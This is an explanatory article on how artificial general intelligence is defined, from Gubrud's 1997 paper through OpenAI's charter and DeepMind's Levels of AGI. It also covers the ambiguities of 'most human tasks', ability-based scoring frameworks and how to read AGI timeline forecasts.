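# Defining artificial general intelligence as human-level performance on most tasks, and when frontier labs expect it

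## What AGI means and where the definition came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most human mental tasks at least as well as people can. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one kind of job. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. A general system could play chess, draft a contract and learn a job that nobody had trained it for. Building AGI is the official purpose of several large AI companies. Their leaders expect it within a few years, and some say it already exists.

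Breadth and skill are separate. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but does nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, could write about almost any subject, but badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived with those early models because there was no limit to the range of things people could ask of them. Joscha Bach, a researcher who was in the field before the AI companies, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than today's models from far less than the whole internet. Their disagreement is at least as much about the meaning of “AGI”, which has long been loosely defined, as about the machines.

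### From arms races to a company charter

The earliest known definition of AGI comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. The paper defines AGI as AI that equals or exceeds the human brain in speed and complexity, can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Gubrud warned that self-replicating molecular factories could let rival states multiply their arsenals within days, so that each would feel pressure to move first. He thought advanced AI could create the same danger even if the factories never worked, because the supply of people limits the size of armies and industries.

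Gubrud's definition is practical: a machine qualifies if it can replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. It need not be conscious or resemble the brain. Gubrud also doubted that such machines would stay at the human level for long, because software does not get tired and its owner can copy it without spending years educating each copy.

The phrase caught on only after other people coined it again. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel knew it would annoy researchers working on other kinds of AI. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*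 that this was simply the best suggestion he received, and that he learned of Gubrud's earlier paper a few years later.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel disliked that term because it implied that every existing system was "weak", and because philosophers already used it for a different claim, that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He also found fault with all three words of "artificial general intelligence", objecting, for instance, that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a very clear idea of what intelligence is.

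The term AGI was useful mostly for social reasons. Talking about thinking machines had been bad for a researcher's career since the funding droughts of the 1990s. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel said that a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 revealed many researchers who had kept quiet about their AGI projects. A yearly conference followed from 2008. Goertzel kept it open to every technical approach, which separated the goal from any particular method. That may be one reason the term has outlived most of the methods its first users favoured.

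OpenAI later adopted the term in its charter, published in April 2018 (one early report was The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018)). The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition drops Gubrud's comparison with the brain and uses paid work as the measure instead. It also requires machines to outperform people, while Gubrud's definition would have allowed them to match people.

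OpenAI has not kept to this wording. *The OpenAI Mission*, in which founders Brockman and Sutskever announced a new legal structure for raising capital, used "automated systems" in place of "highly autonomous systems". OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI*, online in April 2024, used "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by the chief executive, restated the mission without defining AGI. The abbreviation appears twice in that text, compared with twelve times in the charter.

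### Three families of definition

Most current definitions of AGI are based on cognitive ability, paid work or effect on the world. The wordings below come from OpenAI's charter and METR's *AGI*, a short primer by a nonprofit that tests AI models.

| What the definition measures | Exact wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | "match or exceed human-level capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks" | METR, as the common definition |
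| Paid work | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | OpenAI's charter |
| Effect on the world | "societal change comparable to the industrial revolution" | METR, on the related term "transformative AI" |

Cognitive definitions are the easiest to turn into a test. In a framework described by Fortune (2026), Dan Hendrycks and co-authors split intelligence into ten domains that psychologists already measure in people, then compare AI models with a well-educated adult. Paid-work definitions are based on whether a system could do a job. Definitions by effect are based on the results of using AI rather than on its abilities. METR lists two that include numbers. One is $100 billion in profits, a figure that reportedly comes from OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. The other is world economic growth of 10%, the benchmark of Microsoft's chief executive,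 Satya Nadella.

The same machine can pass these tests in different years. If a model matched people on every mental test next spring, hospitals and factories might still need a decade to reorganise around it, and economic growth would stay well under 10% until they did. A company could also earn $100 billion from a system that cannot do half of what an ordinary office worker does. So two people who expect AGI in three years and in fifteen years may agree about the technology but be using different tests.

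Many working definitions mix different standards. In its primer, METR uses AGI to mean AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including projects that last months. This definition combines a standard based on paid work with one based on cognitive ability.

### Superintelligence and high-level machine intelligence

Superintelligence is AI far above the human level. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, distinguish it from AGI by setting separate milestones. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes one milestone as AI that equals or beats the leading human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, which is already a demanding version of AGI. For superintelligence, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) requires AI "much better than the best humans" across the same range of tasks.

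Other writers treat AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text from the US Marine Corps University, describes "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" as an intellect that greatly exceeds ours in every useful domain. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who now talk of AGI mean superintelligence, or else want to know whether the machine is conscious. Gubrud's definition requires neither superintelligence nor consciousness.

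The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers planning a route from the valley can use both ideas, but once they are in the haze they will argue about whether they have entered the cloud. Ord thought in March 2026 that it was already reasonable to argue about whether AGI had arrived. His comparison seems the right way to treat the term's vagueness, which does little harm to a plan made ten years ahead but a great deal to a contract or law that has to take effect on a particular day.

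"High-level machine intelligence" is a term from surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues have asked thousands of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI. "Every task" includes physical work, and "more cheaply" excludes a machine that matches a radiologist at twice the price. One should expect the same person to give a later date for high-level machine intelligence than for AGI, so any comparison between survey dates and chief executives' dates should correct for this difference.

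### Why the wording matters

Companies have made promises that depend on how AGI is defined. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to AGI before it did. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying that clause requires a definition of success and a forecast. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also gave AGI legal consequences, and legislators have since put definitions of AGI and superintelligence into bills. Military analysts are using the term again too. The think tank RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), nearly three decades after Gubrud wrote about much the same fear.

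By Musser's account, the term AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment, and investors have had to price it without knowing which definition is meant. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, said that AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out within days that neither had named a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Il Giornale's *Tutti aspettano l’AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos’è* (2026) found that Altman, Musk and other leading figures all apply different criteria.

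### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A careful forecaster spreads probability over all the coming years, with perhaps some left for "never", though people usually state a timeline as a single year. The chance that AGI arrives by a given year is the sum of the probabilities from now through that year. The median is the date at which this cumulative probability reaches 50%, and the mode is the single most likely year. An 80% interval runs from the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 10% to the date at which it reaches 90%.

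These numbers can lie far apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the AI Futures Project, has published a full distribution for AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the version that Ord discusses, the mode is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030. The 80% interval starts in 2027 and ends some time after 2050. Ord also sorts the probability by US presidential term:

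| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | 100% |

(Kokotajlo's median has since moved about a year and a half earlier, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again. The shape is what matters here.)

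The median falls in the second row, which covers four years and 35 percentage points of probability, or just under 9 a year. A forecaster with a median of 2030 would therefore still bet roughly ten to one against AGI arriving in an average year of that term. A median of 2030 means that AGI is as likely to come after that date as before it, but Ord writes that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened.

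Newspapers have made this mistake with Kokotajlo's own work. In April 2025 he and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario built around the year they then thought most likely. When the group released a new model that winter, The Guardian, The Independent and the Daily Mirror compared that year, which was a mode, with a median-based result from the new model, and reported a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a like-for-like comparison, in which Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. That is a real change, but nobody in the group had ever been confident of 2027.

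Ord's own distribution is wider, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. When Wiblin interviewed Ord in August 2026, Ord would not rule out arrival within nine months. That is consistent with a 2038 median, since the distribution can still give some probability to the next year.

A forecaster's median can also move later without any change of opinion. In the same table, if January 2029 arrives without AGI or any other news, the 28% chance of an earlier arrival is ruled out. The new median is the date that splits the remaining 72% in half, which is when the table's running total reaches 64% (28 plus 36), just after January 2033. The median has moved about three years later only because some of the early dates have passed without AGI.

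## What "most human tasks at human level" leaves undecided

A forecast of AGI can be checked only if people can tell whether AGI has arrived. The common definition, AI that does most human tasks at or above human level, does not settle this by itself. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three unstated choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. The common definition also leaves open what "most" means and what standards apply to the machine, such as how often it may fail and how much help it may get.

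### Which tasks count

Taken literally, "human tasks" include laying bricks and bathing a baby. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine goes into a kitchen it has never seen and makes coffee. Most researchers leave physical tasks out. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from Google DeepMind, counts physical skill as adding to a system's generality but does not require it for AGI. It does require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask a person for help.

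If "most human tasks" means paid work, it leaves out raising one's own children. Morris and colleagues also point out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence have no clear price. OpenAI's wording, "economically valuable work", seems to include physical jobs such as bricklaying, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since it closed its robotics division in 2021.

The law may also stop a hospital from using a system that reads scans well. Morris and colleagues would still give that system credit, because they want the definition to measure what a system can do, regardless of legal and social obstacles.

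### Most of what?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists "most" among the ambiguities in OpenAI's charter. An invented economy with 100 types of task shows how much depends on it:

| Kind of task | Task types | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 60 | 35% | 55% |
| Physical | 25 | 45% | 27% |
| In-person | 15 | 20% | 18% |

Suppose an AI system matches the median worker on every type of desk task and can do nothing else. The share of tasks it can do is then:

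| Unit | All tasks | Non-physical tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Task types | 60% | 80% |
| Hours | 35% | 64% |
| Wages | 55% | 75% |

On the full list, the system does "most" tasks by number of types and by wages, but not by hours. If physical work is excluded, it does most tasks by all three measures. If the standard is then raised from the median worker to an expert, and the system meets it on only 40 of the desk types, it falls short of "most" on the full list, with 40% of types, but still qualifies when physical work is excluded, with 53%.

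Counting types also depends on where someone decides one type ends and the next begins. If a statistician merged the 60 desk types into 20 broader ones, the original system would do 20 types out of 60, or 33%. Hours and wages are less sensitive to this choice, but they change with the technology. If competition from AI halved the pay for desk work and nothing else changed, desk work would fall from 55% of wages to 38%, and the system would fail the wage test.

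The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think every such weighting is arbitrary. One weighting might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, and an equally plausible one would give a very different score.

"Most" can also mean anything from just over half to nearly all. Morris and colleagues decline to name a percentage, but they expect the right one to be very high and still below 100, because individual people are not good at everything either. The invented system falls short of a 90% threshold on every measure in the table.

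### Which people

Older surveys of experts compared AI with a "typical human", while some recent forecasters compare it with the best professionals in each field. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The paper's reason is that real-world work draws on abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually through education. Morris and colleagues instead compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

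The difference is largest for specialised work. The median adult cannot translate Korean or repair a heart valve. A machine that did either badly would outperform the median adult but still be useless to a hospital.

Comparing skill by skill is also more demanding than it looks. Nobody works at the median level of every profession, so a system that has to match the median accountant, the median lawyer and so on is really competing with a whole workforce. Something similar happens in the Burnell framework, which ranks a system against people on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and attention. The framework describes a system above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median on all ten. If the ten scores were unrelated, it would be one person in 1,024. (In practice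 people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share is higher.)

### One system or several

A company could meet the definition with sixty programs that each do one desk task, plus another that routes work among them. Some researchers expect AGI to look much like this. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) describes an "archipelago of experts", in which each system excels in its own domain and is only weakly connected to the others. The paper responds to researchers who see human intelligence as the ability to do more with less, for example by using one mathematical law for both gravity and electromagnetism.

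*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) uses "patchwork AGI" to mean a network of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Such a network might produce a financial analysis that none of its agents could produce alone. How intelligent the network becomes depends partly on how easily agents can replace human labour, because the network will stay sparse while agents are costly to deploy.

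Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole product, including its built-in tools, because developers often keep the inner workings secret and customers use the product as a whole. They admit that, oddly, the same model then counts as more intelligent when somebody writes better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They add that people in the comparison group should have the same tools.

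If AGI is defined by paid work, the number of programs hardly matters, because a clerk can lose a job to sixty programs as well as to one. The number matters more if AGI is defined by cognitive ability. A set of specialized programs may fail on a task that none of them was built for, and Morris and colleagues count learning new tasks as part of generality.

### Reliability, cost and autonomy

An average can hide how unevenly a system performs across tasks. Suppose system A scores 0.8 out of 1 on every task, while system B scores 1 on 80% of tasks and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.8, but the score each meets or exceeds on at least 90% of tasks is 0.8 for A and 0 for B.

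Current AI is more like B than people tend to expect. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A change of phrasing can be enough to cause this. Burnell and colleagues add that one system can get very different results on repeated attempts at the same task, especially if the task has many steps. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will complete a fifty-step task only 36% of the time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus therefore includes reliability comparable to a human's in his definition of AGI.

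Definitions usually leave out cost and speed, although the one in Grace's surveys includes "more cheaply". Burnell and colleagues treat speed as a separate measurement because a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems. Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition and rate it on a separate scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully independent agent. An owner might have good reasons to run a very capable system only as a tool. The word "agent" is no clearer than "AGI". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, which is based on completing tasks independently, and Anthropic's, which is based on a model directing its own processes and use of tools.

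### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
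| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

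A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023, the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were at the Emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy, so their overall rating was Emerging. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the table.

The grid resolves several of the choices above by using skilled adults as the comparison group and excluding physical tasks, consciousness and commercial success. It also puts rival definitions on one scale. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's claim that early language models were already AGI at the Emerging level, most older definitions at Competent, and OpenAI's definition closest to Exceptional. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can then specify which level they mean.

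Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they do not specify which tasks make up the grid's general column or what share of them a system must master, and they offer no benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The invented system above performs at the Competent level on 80% of non-physical task types, but we cannot determine from the grid alone whether that makes it a Competent AGI. The grid also has nothing between "narrow" and "general", which is a large gap. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) divide generality into levels.

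### Is human ability general?

Some critics object to the word "general" itself. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking and seeing, which is why these feel easy to us and are hard for computers. By contrast, ordinary computers easily beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, though he may be the best human player in history. The group concludes that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

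They then group existing definitions by their flaws. A definition that covers every computable task is not feasible, because finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave nothing for each. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. A definition limited to human tasks is feasible but, in their view, inconsistent, because it uses the word "general" for something that is not general. They also object that nobody can assess a definition based on performing tasks, since the list of tasks keeps growing. Their replacement, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do and can also do useful things we cannot. The natural measure would be how fast it learns a new task.

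Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains never have enough of any of these, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

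Goldfeder and colleagues seem to be right about brains, but this only slightly weakens the definition of AGI. "Most human tasks" refers to things people do, and a machine can match people at them whether or not that set of tasks deserves to be called general. The no-free-lunch theorem is about all possible problems, so it doesn't rule out doing well on the few that humans care about. Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal has a similar gap, because someone has to decide which tasks are "important", just as someone has to decide what counts as "most".

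### Does "human-level" have a fixed meaning?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more formal complaint. "Human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a set of tasks or a way to add up the scores. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI without these details is undefined rather than false. To make it well defined, one has to state a family of tasks, a distribution μ giving the weight of each task, a score Π, and a budget B of computing power, time and other resources. The generality of a system A is then its average score on tasks τ drawn from that distribution:

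G(A) = E over τ drawn from μ of Π(τ, A; B)

We can apply this formula to the invented economy if we set Π to 1 when the system matches the median worker and 0 when it does not. Changing only μ, the same system scores 0.60 when every task type has equal weight, 0.35 when task types are weighted by hours, and 0.55 when they are weighted by wages.

Majumdar also proves that very small changes in the distribution can take away a system's AGI status. This mainly affects borderline systems, because when scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 2% of the weight from some tasks to others changes the average by at most two percentage points. The invented system would keep its majority of wages after a 2% shift but could lose it after a 6% shift.

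Majumdar also shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. People can still collect good evidence about a particular system, which is all that examiners of pilots or surgeons do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human standard shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled. It shifts because people stop counting a skill as a sign of intelligence once machines have it, as happened with chess. They also ask why the standard should be humans rather than apes if generality is what matters.

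The usual reply is that a vague word can still have clear cases. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are certainly bald. In a *Nature* comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they offer humans as a clear case of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as a clear case without it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves agree that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure.

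This reply seems correct, and it suggests that a claim about AGI is safe when it holds under every reasonable choice of tasks, weights and comparison group. A system that beat the best experts at 99% of all work, whether counted by types, hours or wages, would pass, and the calculator would fail. The invented desk worker passes under some choices and fails under others, so more testing would not settle whether it is AGI until people agreed on a definition.

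### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues at the University of California San Diego think existing language models are a clear case too. They start from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and remove requirements that individual people would fail. According to Johnson's article for the university, they think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like brain or superhuman ability. They also leave out speed, efficiency and profit.

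Chen and colleagues want to judge whether machines are intelligent as we judge other people, from what they say and do. They sort the evidence into three tiers, the lowest of which is ordinary conversation and literacy. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The middle tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had reached the lower two tiers, and that this was already more than we require of a person to consider them intelligent.

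Many of the objections are about how the models work. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the comments below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, brought up an old thought experiment in which a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. Maudlin argued that the origin of a behaviour is therefore evidence, and that trusting a human's answers more than a machine's is not prejudice. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that statistical text prediction already fully explains a language model's behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the whole argument to functionalism, a theory of mind on which what a system does matters more than what it is made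 of.

These objections may be good ones against the word "intelligence", but they are weak against a definition based on tasks. A look-up table that did most human work would put as many people out of a job as a thinking machine would. Vannacci's argument is also too broad, because by the same reasoning a complete physical explanation of the brain would show that humans are not intelligent.

Other critics accept behaviour as the test but say the models fail it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that benchmarks measure narrow skills in tidy conditions and that companies train models to do well on them. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement, while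 the models gave confident answers even if the text itself flagged the uncertainty.

They also point to weak economic results, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is poor evidence about ability, because firms can be slow to adopt technology that works. Some of their other points are already out of date. They described models as struggling with long tasks, and they played down AI solutions to some lesser-known problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By late 2026, AI agents were often completing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved far better-known conjectures.

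Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even very capable AI to sometimes fail at things that look obvious to us, and they think such errors alone do not show a lack of general intelligence. They also think a high score on one type of test does not prove broad ability. The frequency and severity of an AI's mistakes seem more important than their strangeness.

Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but then call it an anthropocentric bias to include control of a body. They could fix this inconsistency by limiting their definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do.

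Whether general intelligence requires autonomy is harder to settle. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even though it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner replied that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them. Conner has a point even if the definition is based on tasks, because running a laboratory or a shop partly consists of deciding what to do next. A system that never does this is not doing some of the tasks the definition covers.

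Chen and colleagues make a good case that language models have broad abilities and that many of their skills are at or above the level of an ordinary person, but their evidence does not cover "almost all cognitive tasks". Olympiads and exams are the easiest mental work to grade, and results on them are much weaker evidence of how models would perform in jobs that last for months or have no answer key.

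Aguilera Briones tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on performance. It did not hold under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or speed of learning, and it could not be judged under economic definitions because there was no evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The sources date from 2024 and 2025, so some of these verdicts may already be out of date. A verdict under the economic definitions would require workplace data, however well newer models did in exams.

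## Tests of human cognitive abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century designing and checking tests of human thinking. Anyone who defines AGI by cognitive ability can borrow those tests instead of inventing a list of tasks, and two research groups have built AI frameworks this way. Another test, ARC-AGI, focuses more on how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar than on what it can already do.

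### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals.

The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that starts with the correlations between people's scores on many tests. Suppose people who remember digits well also tend to remember words well, but are no better than others at judging musical pitch. The two memory tests then probably draw on one ability and the pitch test on another. Decades of such analysis produced a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

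Hendrycks and colleagues score a model out of 100, giving 10 points to each of ten broad abilities and dividing those points among narrower skills. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each. A tester tries the model on tasks of each kind, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed exam, and judges whether it can do them. Physical skills do not count.

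| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
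| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read a passage quickly; draw circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

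Both models scored zero out of ten on storing new long-term memories. Four of the ten points are for remembering associations, such as the name of someone met yesterday, three are for the gist of stories and events, and three are for exact recall. GPT-5 also scored zero out of four on avoiding invented facts, and got no points for visual reasoning.

Hendrycks and colleagues think users often miss these gaps because strengths in other areas compensate for them. For example, a programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This substitutes a very large working memory for long-term memory, but it is expensive and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. Web search similarly compensates for the model's unreliable recall of facts.

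In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models are much better at solving unfamiliar puzzles, but that improvement would add little to the total score. GPT-5 lost only three points in reasoning, so full marks there would have raised its total from 57 to 60.

Long-term memory could add up to ten points, but it is hard to say how many a newer model should get. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, found that developers had greatly improved memory, mostly by attaching stores of information outside the model. Hendrycks and colleagues consider database lookup a poor substitute for memory, and suggest a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns. A tester who judges the whole product, including any external memory, might give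 full marks to a system that a stricter tester would score at zero.

### What a total can hide

The total score can hide a missing ability. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90, as would one with 9 out of 10 on everything, but only the second could remember on Wednesday a conversation it had with a client on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues use the first system as an example, describe it as having "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. GPT-5 scored 57 and could have reached 90 without being able to store new memories.

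One remedy is to require a minimum score on every ability. If the minimum were 5 points, the second system would pass and the first would fail. GPT-4 would fall short on eight abilities and GPT-5 on five: working memory, both kinds of long-term memory, vision and speed. A stricter rule would rate a system by its weakest ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which would hide two years of progress. Minimum scores are therefore better for deciding whether AGI has arrived than for tracking progress toward it. They also give whoever chose the abilities a lot of influence over the result, since a system could fail just because it uses a mouse slowly.

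Under the definition, only a score of 100 counts as AGI, so no strength can make up for a weakness. Strengths can mask weaknesses when people read 57% as "57% of the way there" or would settle for a score of 90. Even a threshold of 95 would guarantee at least 5 points on every ability, because a system that lost more than 5 on any one of them could not reach 95.

It is less clear that an ordinary well-educated adult would score 100. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents someone who has mastered every area on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. They also chose to weight the ten abilities equally, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If long-term memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44.

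### Comparing each ability with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that earlier frameworks, including this one, lack solid comparisons with human performance. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

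The two lists overlap, but tests based on them would emphasize different abilities. Reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge make up 30 of the 100 points in *A Definition of AGI*, and language models do best in these areas. DeepMind's framework treats general knowledge as one part of memory and social cognition as a separate faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across knowledge, vision and reasoning.

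Burnell and colleagues propose a procedure with three stages:

1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, stay private, and vary in format and in how hard people find them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. The comparison sample of educated adults does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, and how uncertain that figure is.

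The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Unlike a total score, the profile can show that a system beats 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at attention. Percentiles also show how a raw score compares with human performance. Answering 90% of the questions correctly might put a system near the top of the human range on a hard test but near the bottom on an easy one.

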